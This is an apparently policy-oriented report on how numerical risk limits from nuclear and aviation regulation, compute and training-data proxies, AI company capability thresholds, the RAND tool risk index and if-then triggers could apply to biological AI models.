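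The slope of the line is a separate choice. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a slope of −2, as in the Dutch nuclear limit that Koessler and colleagues cite, it must be a hundred times rarer. Starting from HSE's point, the limits are F = 0.01/N and F = 0.5/N²:

| Deaths in one event | Maximum yearly frequency, slope −1 | Maximum yearly frequency, slope −2 |
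|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 billion |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |

HSE meant its criterion for industrial sites and warns that it may not suit even dam failures, so the lower rows are only an illustration. They are still useful for comparison with the invented biological model discussed earlier. With its safeguards, that model added a 1-in-50,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, or 2 expected deaths a year. That chance would be 200 times the limit set by the more lenient line, even though 2 deaths a year may sound tolerable.

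American regulators considered similar rules. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed giving extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000. The reactor company General Atomics offered two possible limit lines. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, one allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths and the other allowed 0.1. The final 1986 objectives instead limit the risk to people near a plant, regardless of how many live there. They don't cover land contamination, and the NRC declined to add a goal for it even after the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

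### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation's best-known limit applies to the probability of an aircraft failure rather than a person's risk of death. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) says a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The approach grew out of British and French work on certifying Concorde.

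The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its limit for catastrophic system failures on past accident rates. Historically, about one serious accident occurred per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so system failures may cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. If an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours. EASA acknowledges in its guidance that the figure of 100 is arbitrary.

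No manufacturer could fly a billion hours to test whether an aircraft meets this limit. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of components, much as nuclear engineers do, and show that backup systems are independent. Regulators also require that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. For software, they require stricter development and checking when the consequences of an error would be worse, and they do not ask for a failure probability.

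The calculation can still be wrong if its assumptions are wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings activated an automatic flight-control function. US accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had assumed pilots would respond faster and more reliably than the crews did.

### Two estimates for a laboratory pandemic

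In 2014 and 2015, scientists tried to calculate a comparable number for biology. They disagreed about the chance that an infected worker at a laboratory that modifies influenza viruses would start a pandemic.

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that such research would cause a pandemic. US records showed four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of work in high-containment laboratories, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. They multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that one infection would spread worldwide, which gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. After allowing for a wide range of possible death tolls, they arrived at 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

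Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose laboratory did such research, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that records pooled from many laboratories, which handled quite different organisms, did not describe his laboratory. He allowed for its additional containment, trained and vaccinated staff, protective equipment, and plans to treat and isolate anyone infected, and estimated less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range corresponds to one every 1,000 to 10,000 years, so the estimates differ by a factor of at least 3 million.

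A numerical limit would not have settled the matter, because the competing estimates fall on opposite sides of it. The lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range implies a pandemic that kills about 20 million people. HSE's line, extended with a slope of −1, would allow one such event in 2 billion years. Fouchier's estimate is about 16 times below that limit, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is 200,000 times above it.

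Most of the gap comes from disagreement over whether the average record of other laboratories is a fair guide to a particularly careful one. Fouchier was right that better precautions should reduce the risk, but almost nobody had measured by how much. Multiplying the reductions together also assumes that the precautions fail independently, but one mistake can defeat several of them. For example, a worker who wrongly believes a sample is inactive may take it out of containment and remove their protective equipment. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure is also limited because it depends on only four infections, but an estimate of one in 33 billion years requires far more confidence in the model than anyone could justify.

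The US government paused funding for some of this research in October 2014 and commissioned a formal assessment. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific delivered it in 2016 as *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research*, where "gain of function" means giving an organism new or enhanced properties. Gryphon concluded that data on human error in biological laboratories were too poor to predict reliably how often accidents would cause infections. It therefore concentrated on relative risk, or how much more dangerous it would be to work with a modified virus than an unmodified one. It treated deliberate misuse less quantitatively than accidents, and made only qualitative assessments of the benefits and of the risks from published information. The study gave the government a better idea of which experiments deserved concern, but no absolute estimate of risk to compare with a limit.

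### What carries over to biological models

Limits on individual risk are poorly suited to pandemics, which can spread far beyond the people near a facility. HSE considers a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million broadly acceptable for people near a factory. Applied to 8 billion people, the same risk would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year. A biological standard would need a limit on total harm, probably with a separate curve for the worst outcomes.

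Showing that a biological model meets a numerical risk limit is harder still. Nuclear and aviation engineers know how their designs work and have long records of how pumps, valves and sensors fail. A biological model has no comparable set of parts whose failure rates could be combined to estimate deaths. Its developer can measure how often a safeguard fails in a test, but not how many people will attempt an attack or how many of them will succeed in the laboratory.

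Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate safeguards is also less reliable when someone is attacking them, because an attacker, unlike a faulty pump, can look for the weakest safeguard, try it repeatedly, or choose a route that avoids several. The NRC excluded sabotage from its 1983 nuclear safety goals because there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases", and said it would do everything necessary to keep the risk very low. EASA's guidance on aircraft system failures also excludes sabotage. Deliberate misuse is a large part of the risk from biological models, so a limit that excluded it would not serve much of its purpose.

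Supporters of a numerical limit can reply that nuclear regulators did not wait for good data either. When the NRC's committee drafted its trial goals in 1980, Three Mile Island was the only major accident at an American commercial reactor. In its 1986 policy, the NRC acknowledged "a direct lack of severe accident experience". Britain built its first nuclear stations before anyone could quantify the risk of plant failure.

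This is a good argument for setting a goal, since society can decide how much risk it will tolerate before anyone can measure that risk well. It is a weaker argument that a particular model meets the goal. Nuclear engineers lacked accidents to study, but they could estimate much of the risk from the behaviour of parts and correct their estimates later. By 2011, the cores of five large power reactors had melted in roughly 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about 1 per 3,000 reactor-years, compared with NRC's benchmark of 1 per 10,000. The comparison is rough because the reactors differed in design and only one was American, but it gave regulators a reason to question their risk models. Making the same check for biological models would require several engineered pandemics, and nobody should wait for those.

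A numerical risk threshold for biological models would therefore work better as a way to judge whether the rules as a whole are strict enough, which is how NRC uses its goals, than as a pass mark for each release. Other parts of these systems are easier to apply to individual models. Aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures doesn't require estimating a probability, and it would rule out relying on one safeguard for a model that could contribute to a pandemic. For hazards that nobody can quantify, HSE builds credible scenarios and assumes the worse answer where evidence is missing. For example, it treats a suspected carcinogen as if it causes cancer. A regulator could similarly assume that a model has a dangerous capability until tests give good reason to think otherwise.

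Many safeguards on biological models are software, so nuclear regulators' caution about software is relevant too. In 1992 HSE considered 1 failure in 10,000 uses the lowest rate that anyone could justifiably claim for a computer-based safety system, and it required a simpler backup built with conventional hardware. That figure was for random faults and ordinary use. A developer would need very strong evidence to claim even that rate for a safeguard that has to withstand deliberate attack.

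## Thresholds on risk, on capability and on proxies

If a numerical risk limit cannot serve as a pass mark for each release, a standard needs a threshold that developers and regulators can check more easily. It could use a capability threshold, which limits what a model can do, or a proxy threshold, which limits something easy to count, such as training computation, as a stand-in for capability or risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* treats capability thresholds as a compromise, because capability is easier to measure than risk and is a better indicator of risk than computation is.

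A government deciding how much danger to accept from all models together needs a risk threshold, since capability and proxy thresholds are not stated in terms of harm. A proxy helps to sort many models, most of them harmless, before anyone pays for tests, and a developer can check it before training begins. Companies mostly use capability thresholds for decisions about a particular model. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 count by the evaluation group METR that found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published company safety policies.

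### Deriving one threshold from another

Koessler and colleagues proposed that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds, and a regulator could then derive a proxy from the capability threshold. In the invented example, a limit of 2 added deaths a year corresponded to raising an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000, which in turn corresponded to some result on a test. The regulator would find the smallest amount of training computation with which any model tested so far had reached that result, and set the line somewhat lower. Most models above the line would turn out to be harmless, which is tolerable if crossing it leads to a test but much less so if it leads to a ban.

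Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold also depends on conditions outside the model. Suppose an attack needs both information and laboratory work. The model raises the chance of getting the information right from 10% to 50%, and the chance of succeeding in the laboratory is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance of success rises from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. With two attempts a year and 100,000 deaths from each success, expected deaths rise from 20 to 100 a year. If the laboratory work were ten times harder, they would rise from 2 to 10. The model would get the same test score in both cases, but it would add 80 expected deaths a year in the first and 8 in the second. A capability threshold that is strict enough today may therefore be too loose once automated equipment makes laboratory work easier, so someone has to redo the derivation from time to time.

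Anterola and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, trying to translate the companies' existing thresholds into expected harm. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate of current damage, about $500 billion a year, and from tests in which AI agents attack a simulated corporate network. They produced a figure, although many of the inputs were their own assumptions. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any figure. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and experts have not agreed on how to test whether AI helps with the later, more physical stages. Anterola and colleagues also describe the companies' thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification, which leaves outsiders unable to tell how much risk the companies have implicitly accepted.

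### The 2023 rule on computation

A US executive order on AI set the best-known proxy threshold for biological models in October 2023. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The lower threshold made sense because biological models are small. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each letter of training data. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on nine trillion letters, which gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 20 times the biological threshold but a fiftieth of the general one. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues list Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3 as above the biological threshold. The incoming administration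 revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the Arc Institute posted its paper on Evo 2.

If the rule had survived, it would not have covered most models in the field. A model with one billion parameters would have to train on about 17 trillion letters to reach 10²³ operations, nearly twice as many letters as Evo 2 trained on. Most models in Epoch AI's catalogue are around that size or smaller, and small purpose-built tools still outperform large models on some tasks.

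Fine-tuning is an even bigger gap. Training Evo 2 on another billion letters of DNA would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, around one four-hundredth of the biological threshold, and might considerably change what the model can do. A rule that counts only the new computation would miss the modified version, while one that also counts the original training would require a report for every project built on Evo 2, including harmless ones.

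Parameter count is a worse proxy than computation. A developer can halve the parameters, double the training data and use the same amount of computation, and perhaps get a better model. Neither measure reflects what the model learned. Two models of the same size, one trained on plant enzymes and the other on viruses, could differ greatly in pathogen-relevant capability. The order's focus on "sequence data" also left out models trained on protein structures or images of cells, unless they exceeded the general threshold.

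Computation is still easy to measure and hard to dispute, so people keep proposing thresholds based on it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) recommends federal rules for advanced AI models and automated laboratories that exceed set levels of computation and biological capability. If a model had to exceed both, the rules would miss a small but dangerous one. For biological tools, it would be safer to apply a capability threshold on its own and use computation only to decide which large models to test first.

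### Limits on training data

The main alternative to a limit on computation is a limit on data. It can also be applied before training starts, because developers already know what data they plan to use. It also targets a scarce input. Pannu and colleagues describe data on biological function, as opposed to sequences and static structures, as a barrier to more capable models, and the National Academies reached a similar conclusion about viruses.

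The proposal for graded biosecurity data levels borrows from laboratory safety, where staff take stricter precautions with more dangerous organisms. Most biological data would stay open, and controls would tighten for the small share most likely to give a model dangerous capabilities. A standard could use the same levels as a threshold, so that training a model of any size on data above a certain level would trigger tests or limits on release. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues similarly recommend access controls based on how sensitive a dataset is, along with a federal office for biological data and more disclosure from developers about the biological data they use.

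A data threshold handles fine-tuning better than a computation threshold does, because adding restricted data to an open model would cross it however little computation the work took. But this only helps if the data are hard to get. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes an open genomic model whose developers left out some data as a precaution. Within weeks, other scientists had largely undone this by training the model further. Nobody can recall data that are already public, so the controls would work best on unpublished results from new experiments.

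Data thresholds have other drawbacks. A model may learn enough from harmless organisms to make useful predictions about dangerous ones, and a data threshold would miss such a model. Vaccine researchers also need much of the same sensitive data. A public list of restricted datasets would be an information hazard, a risk created by publishing true information, because attackers could use it to learn which data are worth having. Data still seems the better proxy for biological models, since the danger from a small specialised model depends far more on its training data than on the amount of computation used to train it.

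### What the companies have written

General-purpose models have the most developed capability thresholds. Anthropic's current wording is in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and which the company still listed as current on December 2. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also governs Google DeepMind's models, dates from April. OpenAI's High and Critical levels come from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026 the company added a *Frontier Governance Framework* with its own risk tiers, but it has continued to use the High and Critical levels to assess new models.

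| Company | Help for people with limited skills or resources | Help for experts, or with novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Novel weapons: replaces the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention |
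| Google | Tracked level: creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm. Critical level: leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" | None |

The companies agree most closely about people with limited expertise, which the Frontier Model Forum calls an emerging consensus. They agree less about the baseline for comparing a model. OpenAI's High level uses a novice with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023, while Google uses a world without generative AI. Google's wording is the closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but Google gives no number for "severe".

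Reaching a threshold rarely stops a project outright. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. Google requires an assessment of residual risk at both of its levels. At the critical level it also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic promises to maintain protections that include automated filters and special access for trusted users. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but does not commit to adopting them unilaterally.

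### How much help is "significant"

All the companies either describe the help that matters as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", or do not specify how much uplift counts. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this is ambiguous, so developers have to use their own judgement and outsiders cannot easily compare them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices (one in 10,000) or all of them.

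Pannu and colleagues cite an early Anthropic test with a more exact threshold, a 25% gain in accuracy on weapons-related questions compared with using Google alone. Anyone with the questions could have checked the result, but it was unclear how a 25% gain would affect the chance of an attack. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an overall argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It said fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than necessary.

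The overall argument has turned out to be hard to make. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a document on the model's testing and safety. Anthropic acknowledged there that, for the lower threshold, "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". It also wrote that "many models already" gave significant help if the wording of the higher threshold was taken at face value, but it considered that reading too literal and said it would probably revise the text.

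In May 2026, Anthropic revised the higher threshold to require more help from the model but less harm. Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new wording, it must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists, of whom there might be only hundreds, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

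The change soon mattered, because in the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the models did not cross the higher threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Apart from the size of the damage, that is close to how the old threshold was described. Anthropic had explained the revision beforehand, and the new wording is more precise. But a company that can rewrite a threshold as its models approach it is not bound by it in the way a regulated firm would be, so a standard should give someone else the power to change thresholds.

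### Acting before anyone is sure

One response to vague thresholds is precautionary activation, in which a developer switches on safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Later that year, OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached its High level, but treated the model as if it had. The practice has become routine for the lower threshold. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having the lower capability and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections. OpenAI has used similar reasoning outside biology, concluding that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model.

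The case for precaution is that a missing safeguard could contribute to a catastrophe, while an unnecessary one frustrates users until the company relaxes it. But that frustration can be considerable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. Anthropic continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where many of the people developing treatments work.

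Precautions for open weights have to come before release, because a developer cannot switch on safeguards afterwards. The cautious choice is to withhold the weights, but doing this for every untested biological model would stop a great deal of harmless academic work, since few university groups could prove that their models lack dangerous capabilities. A data threshold could help if models trained only on low-risk data were presumed safe and only the developers of other models had to prove safety.

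Precaution works less well at the higher thresholds. A company needs evidence about nearly the whole process of developing a weapon to conclude that a model has crossed one, and no one can ethically test that process from end to end. One missing or doubtful part is enough to conclude that it hasn't. The evidence will therefore tend to favour "not crossed" even when everyone involved is honest. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, found that Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on the model's failure to provide things like strategic judgement and expert-level ideas in exercises with people.

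This is the argument for intermediate warning levels. A company would tie these levels to things it can measure, such as how much time a model saves on a harmless stand-in task or how often an expert has to correct the model, and would commit to a response before seeing the results. Partial evidence would then count in favour of more protection.

Google has partly done this. Its tracked level covers less severe harm, and it sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. However, if Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level, it may update the alert threshold. That is sensible when the original test was too easy, but a company under commercial pressure could use the same option to avoid acting. Companies still have to judge where to set warning levels, but they have the advantage of making most of that judgement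 before they know the result.

### Adapting the thresholds to sequence models

Much of the companies' wording concerns users who lack knowledge. A sequence model doesn't explain anything, so a novice with no other help gains very little from it. Almost any biological foundation model would therefore fall below a threshold based on novices, however useful it was to a hostile expert. A suitable threshold would be based on a trained biologist, or on a less experienced person whose AI agent operates the model. The second case requires testing the agent and the model together, because they might cross the threshold in combination even if neither does alone.

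For a protein design model, the baseline also has to change from search engines and old chatbots to earlier design tools and ordinary laboratory methods, as they stood at a fixed date.

Pannu and colleagues point out that assessors need computational tasks to test a sequence model, because they cannot question it in words as they do a chatbot. Evo 2's developers adapted ProteinGym, an existing benchmark for protein models. Assessors should also test a version they fine-tuned themselves, since attackers would not be limited to the published version.

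The threshold would also have to trigger different safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI can add a filter to a model they host and adjust it later. For a downloadable sequence model, the threshold has to govern the release itself, determining whether the developer may publish the weights, must use managed access, or should retrain without certain data. Google's framework allows weaker security than it recommends if the company judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. A biological standard might reasonably allow the same exception, but someone other than the developer should decide when it applies.

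A single analysis for a whole class of models would spare university groups most of this work, and Anthropic's policy allows something similar for general-purpose models. RAND, a US research organisation, has proposed triggers specifically for biological tools.

### Concentrating on pandemics

A threshold must also specify which harms count. Pannu and colleagues, most of them at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argue in *PLOS Computational Biology* that tests should first address capabilities that could help cause a pandemic in people, or a comparable event in animals, plants or the environment.

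Pannu and colleagues argue that testing every model for its possible contribution to any biological accident or crime, however small, would be an enormous job. They also argue that a transmissible pathogen can keep spreading, strain health systems and force governments into containment measures that are themselves harmful, whereas the damage from a toxin or a non-transmissible pathogen is self-limiting, even if it kills many people. They acknowledge that this focus differs from traditional biosafety, which pays more attention to common, less serious accidents. They also want restrictions to be narrow, because scientific information is difficult to control, both legally and in practice.

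They would define the scope by what a model can do rather than by a list of named pathogens. A list is easy to follow, but it can create false confidence about everything left off it, and modern biotechnology often combines parts of different organisms. In their 2024 preprint, Pannu and colleagues added that a test should measure whether a model makes such harm more likely "regardless of human intent". A pandemic that began with a well-meaning researcher's mistake would therefore count.

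Expected harm gives some reason to put pandemics first. An attack that kills 500 people would have to be 20,000 times as likely as a pandemic that kills 10 million to cause the same number of expected deaths. With present tools, though, the difference in likelihood could be that large or larger. The National Academies judged that design tools could already design toxins but not pandemic viruses. A standard limited to pandemics would ignore the harm that these tools can most plausibly contribute to now.

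Pannu and colleagues propose an order of priority, which leaves room for other harms. A standard could include them by using two levels, similar to Google's. It could require withheld weights and full safety cases only for models with pandemic potential, and apply lighter requirements, such as a short assessment and a record of who has access, to models whose misuse would cause only local harm. Many models have no plausible route to either kind of harm and would be exempt from both sets of requirements.

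## Scoring systems and if-then triggers for biological tools

Models must be sorted by risk before a standard can exempt the harmless ones and require close review of the dangerous ones. Testing more than a thousand tools in depth would be very expensive, so researchers have tried grading them to find the few that most need it. Others have proposed if-then triggers, which are responses agreed in advance that take effect when a stated capability appears.

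### The Global Risk Index

Webster and colleagues published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in 2025 for RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation on the project, describes the method. The team defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, found 1,131 tools, and narrowed them to 57 at the leading edge. It looked at when and where the tools had appeared and how they might fit into a chain of events leading to harm. It then gave each of the 57 a single score that combined its misuse-relevant capabilities with its maturity and availability.

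RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results as colours, while Zakaria gives them as recommendations:

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | High concern, action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action after a case-by-case assessment |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action required |

Neither 23% nor 1% is a reliable estimate of the share of biological tools that are dangerous. The 23% is the share of Red tools among the 57 that were scored, and the team deliberately picked advanced ones. The 1% is the 13 Red tools as a share of all 1,131, but nobody scored the other 1,074.

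According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, 8 of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. This is partly because availability counts towards the score, so an open tool is more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable private one. The figure shows that several worrying tools are already out of anyone's control, but not that dangerous tools are more likely than others to be open.

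Including availability in the score makes sense for a government deciding what to worry about today. It is less useful for deciding whether a developer should release a new model, because the model's availability depends on that decision. A private model could have a modest score until the developer publishes its weights. A regulator considering a release would need to see the capability score separately.

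The scores also seem to rest mainly on published information rather than tests of the tools. Zakaria describes the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, such as interacting with them or running computational tests, and RAND calls existing assessments of biological tools "mostly static and descriptive". Scores based on papers can be too high, because scientists have reasons to present their model's results favourably, or too low, because they rarely report how well it performs on tasks that only an attacker would care about. A Red rating is therefore a good reason to test a tool before deciding whether to ban it.

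Outsiders cannot check the ratings because the index does not name the 57 tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper written at a weekend research event, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a way to avoid giving attackers a list of tools to seek out. To study the rules for protein engineering, the category with the most tools needing immediate action, they had to build a substitute list from Epoch AI's data. Their list had 361 models but left out the influential ESM-2 and ESM-3, which Epoch AI classes as general purpose, and another widely used protein design tool that was missing from the data.

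Keeping the names secret is probably right for a public document, but it would not work for a binding standard. A developer whose tool is rated Red has to know the rating, see the reasons and be able to contest them. A regulator could share this information and hear challenges privately, and let independent reviewers with security clearance check a sample of the scores.

### A continuous index and a calculator

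Most of the 57 tools had come out in the 18 months before the research, according to Zakaria. If that pace continued, a team that repeated the research every 18 months would find mostly new leading tools each time. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* uses data from Webster and colleagues to show that the total number of tools is also growing.

RAND is therefore developing the Risk Index Observatory, a version of the index that it plans to update continuously. Eventually, automated web searches would find new tools soon after release. A specialised language model would screen the tools using their technical descriptions, and experts would review those it flagged. The public would see summaries on a website, while trusted government users would get detailed assessments and early warnings.

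Automation would make it easier to screen many tools, but the results would still depend on what developers write about them. A harmless-sounding description could, deliberately or not, get a risky tool past the language model. Experts could estimate how often this happens by also reviewing a random sample of the tools the model did not flag. If they reviewed 100 and found two that deserved attention, they could expect about 20 more in every 1,000 unflagged tools they had not reviewed. The estimate would be rough, but without it nobody would know how much to trust the model when it does not flag a tool.

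RAND also plans a calculator for developers. They would enter a tool's characteristics and planned form of release, and the calculator would estimate its risk and suggest voluntary safeguards. RAND says the calculator will do this "without functioning as a safety certificate". The disclaimer is necessary because developers supply all the answers and nobody tests the tool, so a developer who disliked the result could change the answers until it improved.

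The calculator could still help a university group with no biosecurity specialist compare the estimates for open release and managed access before deciding how to release its tool. A regulator could also require developers to file their answers before release, without accepting the score as proof of safety. The filing would provide a record if a developer had described its tool falsely.

### Why a score is not a limit

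RAND has also published a narrower scoring method, *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (February 2026). It covers the use of AI to modify selected capabilities of viruses, so it is closer than the index to the pandemic risks that Pannu and colleagues want assessors to put first. RAND acknowledges that evidence or consensus is still needed to determine which scores are too high. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models refuse risky biology requests, cites both the method and the index.

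That choice can change the results a great deal. Suppose assessors give eight imaginary tools up to 10 points for capability and up to 10 for availability, then add the two:

| Tool | Capability | Availability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| E | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| F | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| G | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| H | 3 | 8 | 11 |

Lowering the Red threshold from 16 points to 15 raises the number of Red tools from two of the eight to five. A newspaper could therefore report that a quarter of the tools are dangerous or that most are, depending only on the threshold. How the points are combined also matters. Multiplying them would put D ahead of C and E, with F only one point behind those two.

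C is the most capable of the eight tools and ties for third in total score only because it is hard to obtain. If its developer published the weights and its availability score rose to 10, it would have the highest total. A standard that gave C lighter treatment because of its total would therefore need to require reassessment before any change in access.

An intermediate category like the index's Amber makes the cut-off less important. If Red started at 16 and an expert assessed each tool scoring from 13 to 15, C, D and E would all get a closer look. Amber would still have a lower cut-off, but a mistake there would matter less because the tools near it have lower scores.

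Even perfect scores and a sensible cut-off would not show whether the tools were safe enough, because the scores only rank the tools against each other. Judging safety requires comparing the harm each tool adds with a risk limit. Suppose the limit is 2 added deaths a year for each tool, and that A, the riskiest, adds 1 and H, the least risky, adds 0.1. All eight tools are within the limit, including the ones rated Red. If new equipment then made attackers 50 times more likely to succeed in the laboratory, A would add 50 deaths a year and H would add 5. All eight would then exceed the limit, but their scores and order would not change.

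Chan and colleagues recognise this problem in their own grading of biological AI. They assign tiers by capability, accessibility and possible consequences, and describe a tier as "not a fixed property of a capability" because it depends on context. For instance, they place AI agents that can run laboratory work in the High tier because the risk grows with the agent's autonomy, even if each output is unremarkable on its own. They present the tiers as a rough guide for governance, not a validated scoring system.

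Turning a score into a limit would require estimates of expected harm for tools at several points on the scale. Anterola and colleagues tried to make similar estimates for company capability thresholds and found the evidence in biology too weak. For now, scores are best used to decide which tools to test first, because a mistake in the order wastes some time but does not by itself get a tool approved or banned.

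### Watching the data

Scoring systems assess existing tools. The National Academies recommended that the US government start earlier, with the data that developers would need to build a more dangerous tool. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post by a University of Virginia author, reproduces the recommendation. If someone collects dataset "x", the government should monitor for capability "y". If a developer achieves "y", the government should watch for output "z". The Academies recommended that the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute do this monitoring, and suggested that they could evaluate tools in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

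The blog post calls good training data a leading indicator of new capabilities, and argues that monitoring it is better than restricting research because of speculation about what AI might do. The main practical advantage of monitoring data is that the government has more time to respond. Suppose a dataset takes two years to collect, a model takes six months to train on it, and the government needs nine months to assess the model's implications and choose a response. If the government starts when data collection starts, it finishes 21 months before the model exists, but if it waits for a paper with downloadable weights, it finishes nine months after anyone can copy them.

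A trigger tied to a scientific publication can take effect much later if it requires peer review. The paper on AI-designed phages, for example, appeared in *Science* 11 months after the team first posted it. Peer review makes a false alarm less likely, but a false alarm does little harm if the only response is to start an assessment.

Monitoring datasets can miss worrying capabilities. Companies increasingly train on private data that outsiders can't see. A developer might also combine several ordinary datasets, or use a better training method, and reach a capability with much less data than expected. The absence of a worrying dataset is therefore only weak evidence that no worrying capability exists, and governments would still need to test the models.

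The Academies' plan also mostly calls for the government to monitor and evaluate, and none of its "then" clauses requires restrictions. This was reasonable in March 2025, when the committee thought the most dangerous capabilities were still out of reach. But the recommendation doesn't specify what an official should do after following every step and confirming a serious danger.

### From warning to response

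RAND's latest proposal, *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, December 2026), describes hazardous capabilities, sets risk thresholds for them and matches them with policy responses. Some of the responses prepare for capabilities that may appear later. Berke and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in AI-enabled technology, and that current rules cannot respond to a new hazard in close to real time. RAND initiated the study and paid for it from its own funds and philanthropic gifts. No agency has to follow the proposal.

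Manlangit and colleagues found the same gap in a narrower review of 18 American and British laws, policies and guidelines as of April 2026. None created an enforceable trigger for AI-generated protein designs that applied before someone made physical material. The paper was a quick proof of concept without independent legal checks, but RAND's broader study supports its conclusion.

An abstract plan shows what a complete trigger would have to include. The actors and deadlines here are invented:

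| If | Then | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work starts on dataset X | Develop a test for capability Y | The agency funding the data | Before the data are ready |
| A model shows early signs of Y | Hold back the weights and assess the model fully | The developer and a government testing institute | 30 days |
| The assessment confirms Y | Permit managed access only | A regulator | Immediately |
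| An open model already has Y | Strengthen checks on DNA orders and prepare medical countermeasures | Health and security agencies | Start immediately |

Responses with greater downsides should require stronger evidence. Preparing a test for a dangerous capability wastes a little money if the capability never appears, so a plausible warning is enough. Restricting access could delay a vaccine, so it should need stronger evidence. If every step required proof, the early steps might come too late, after the model's weights were already public.

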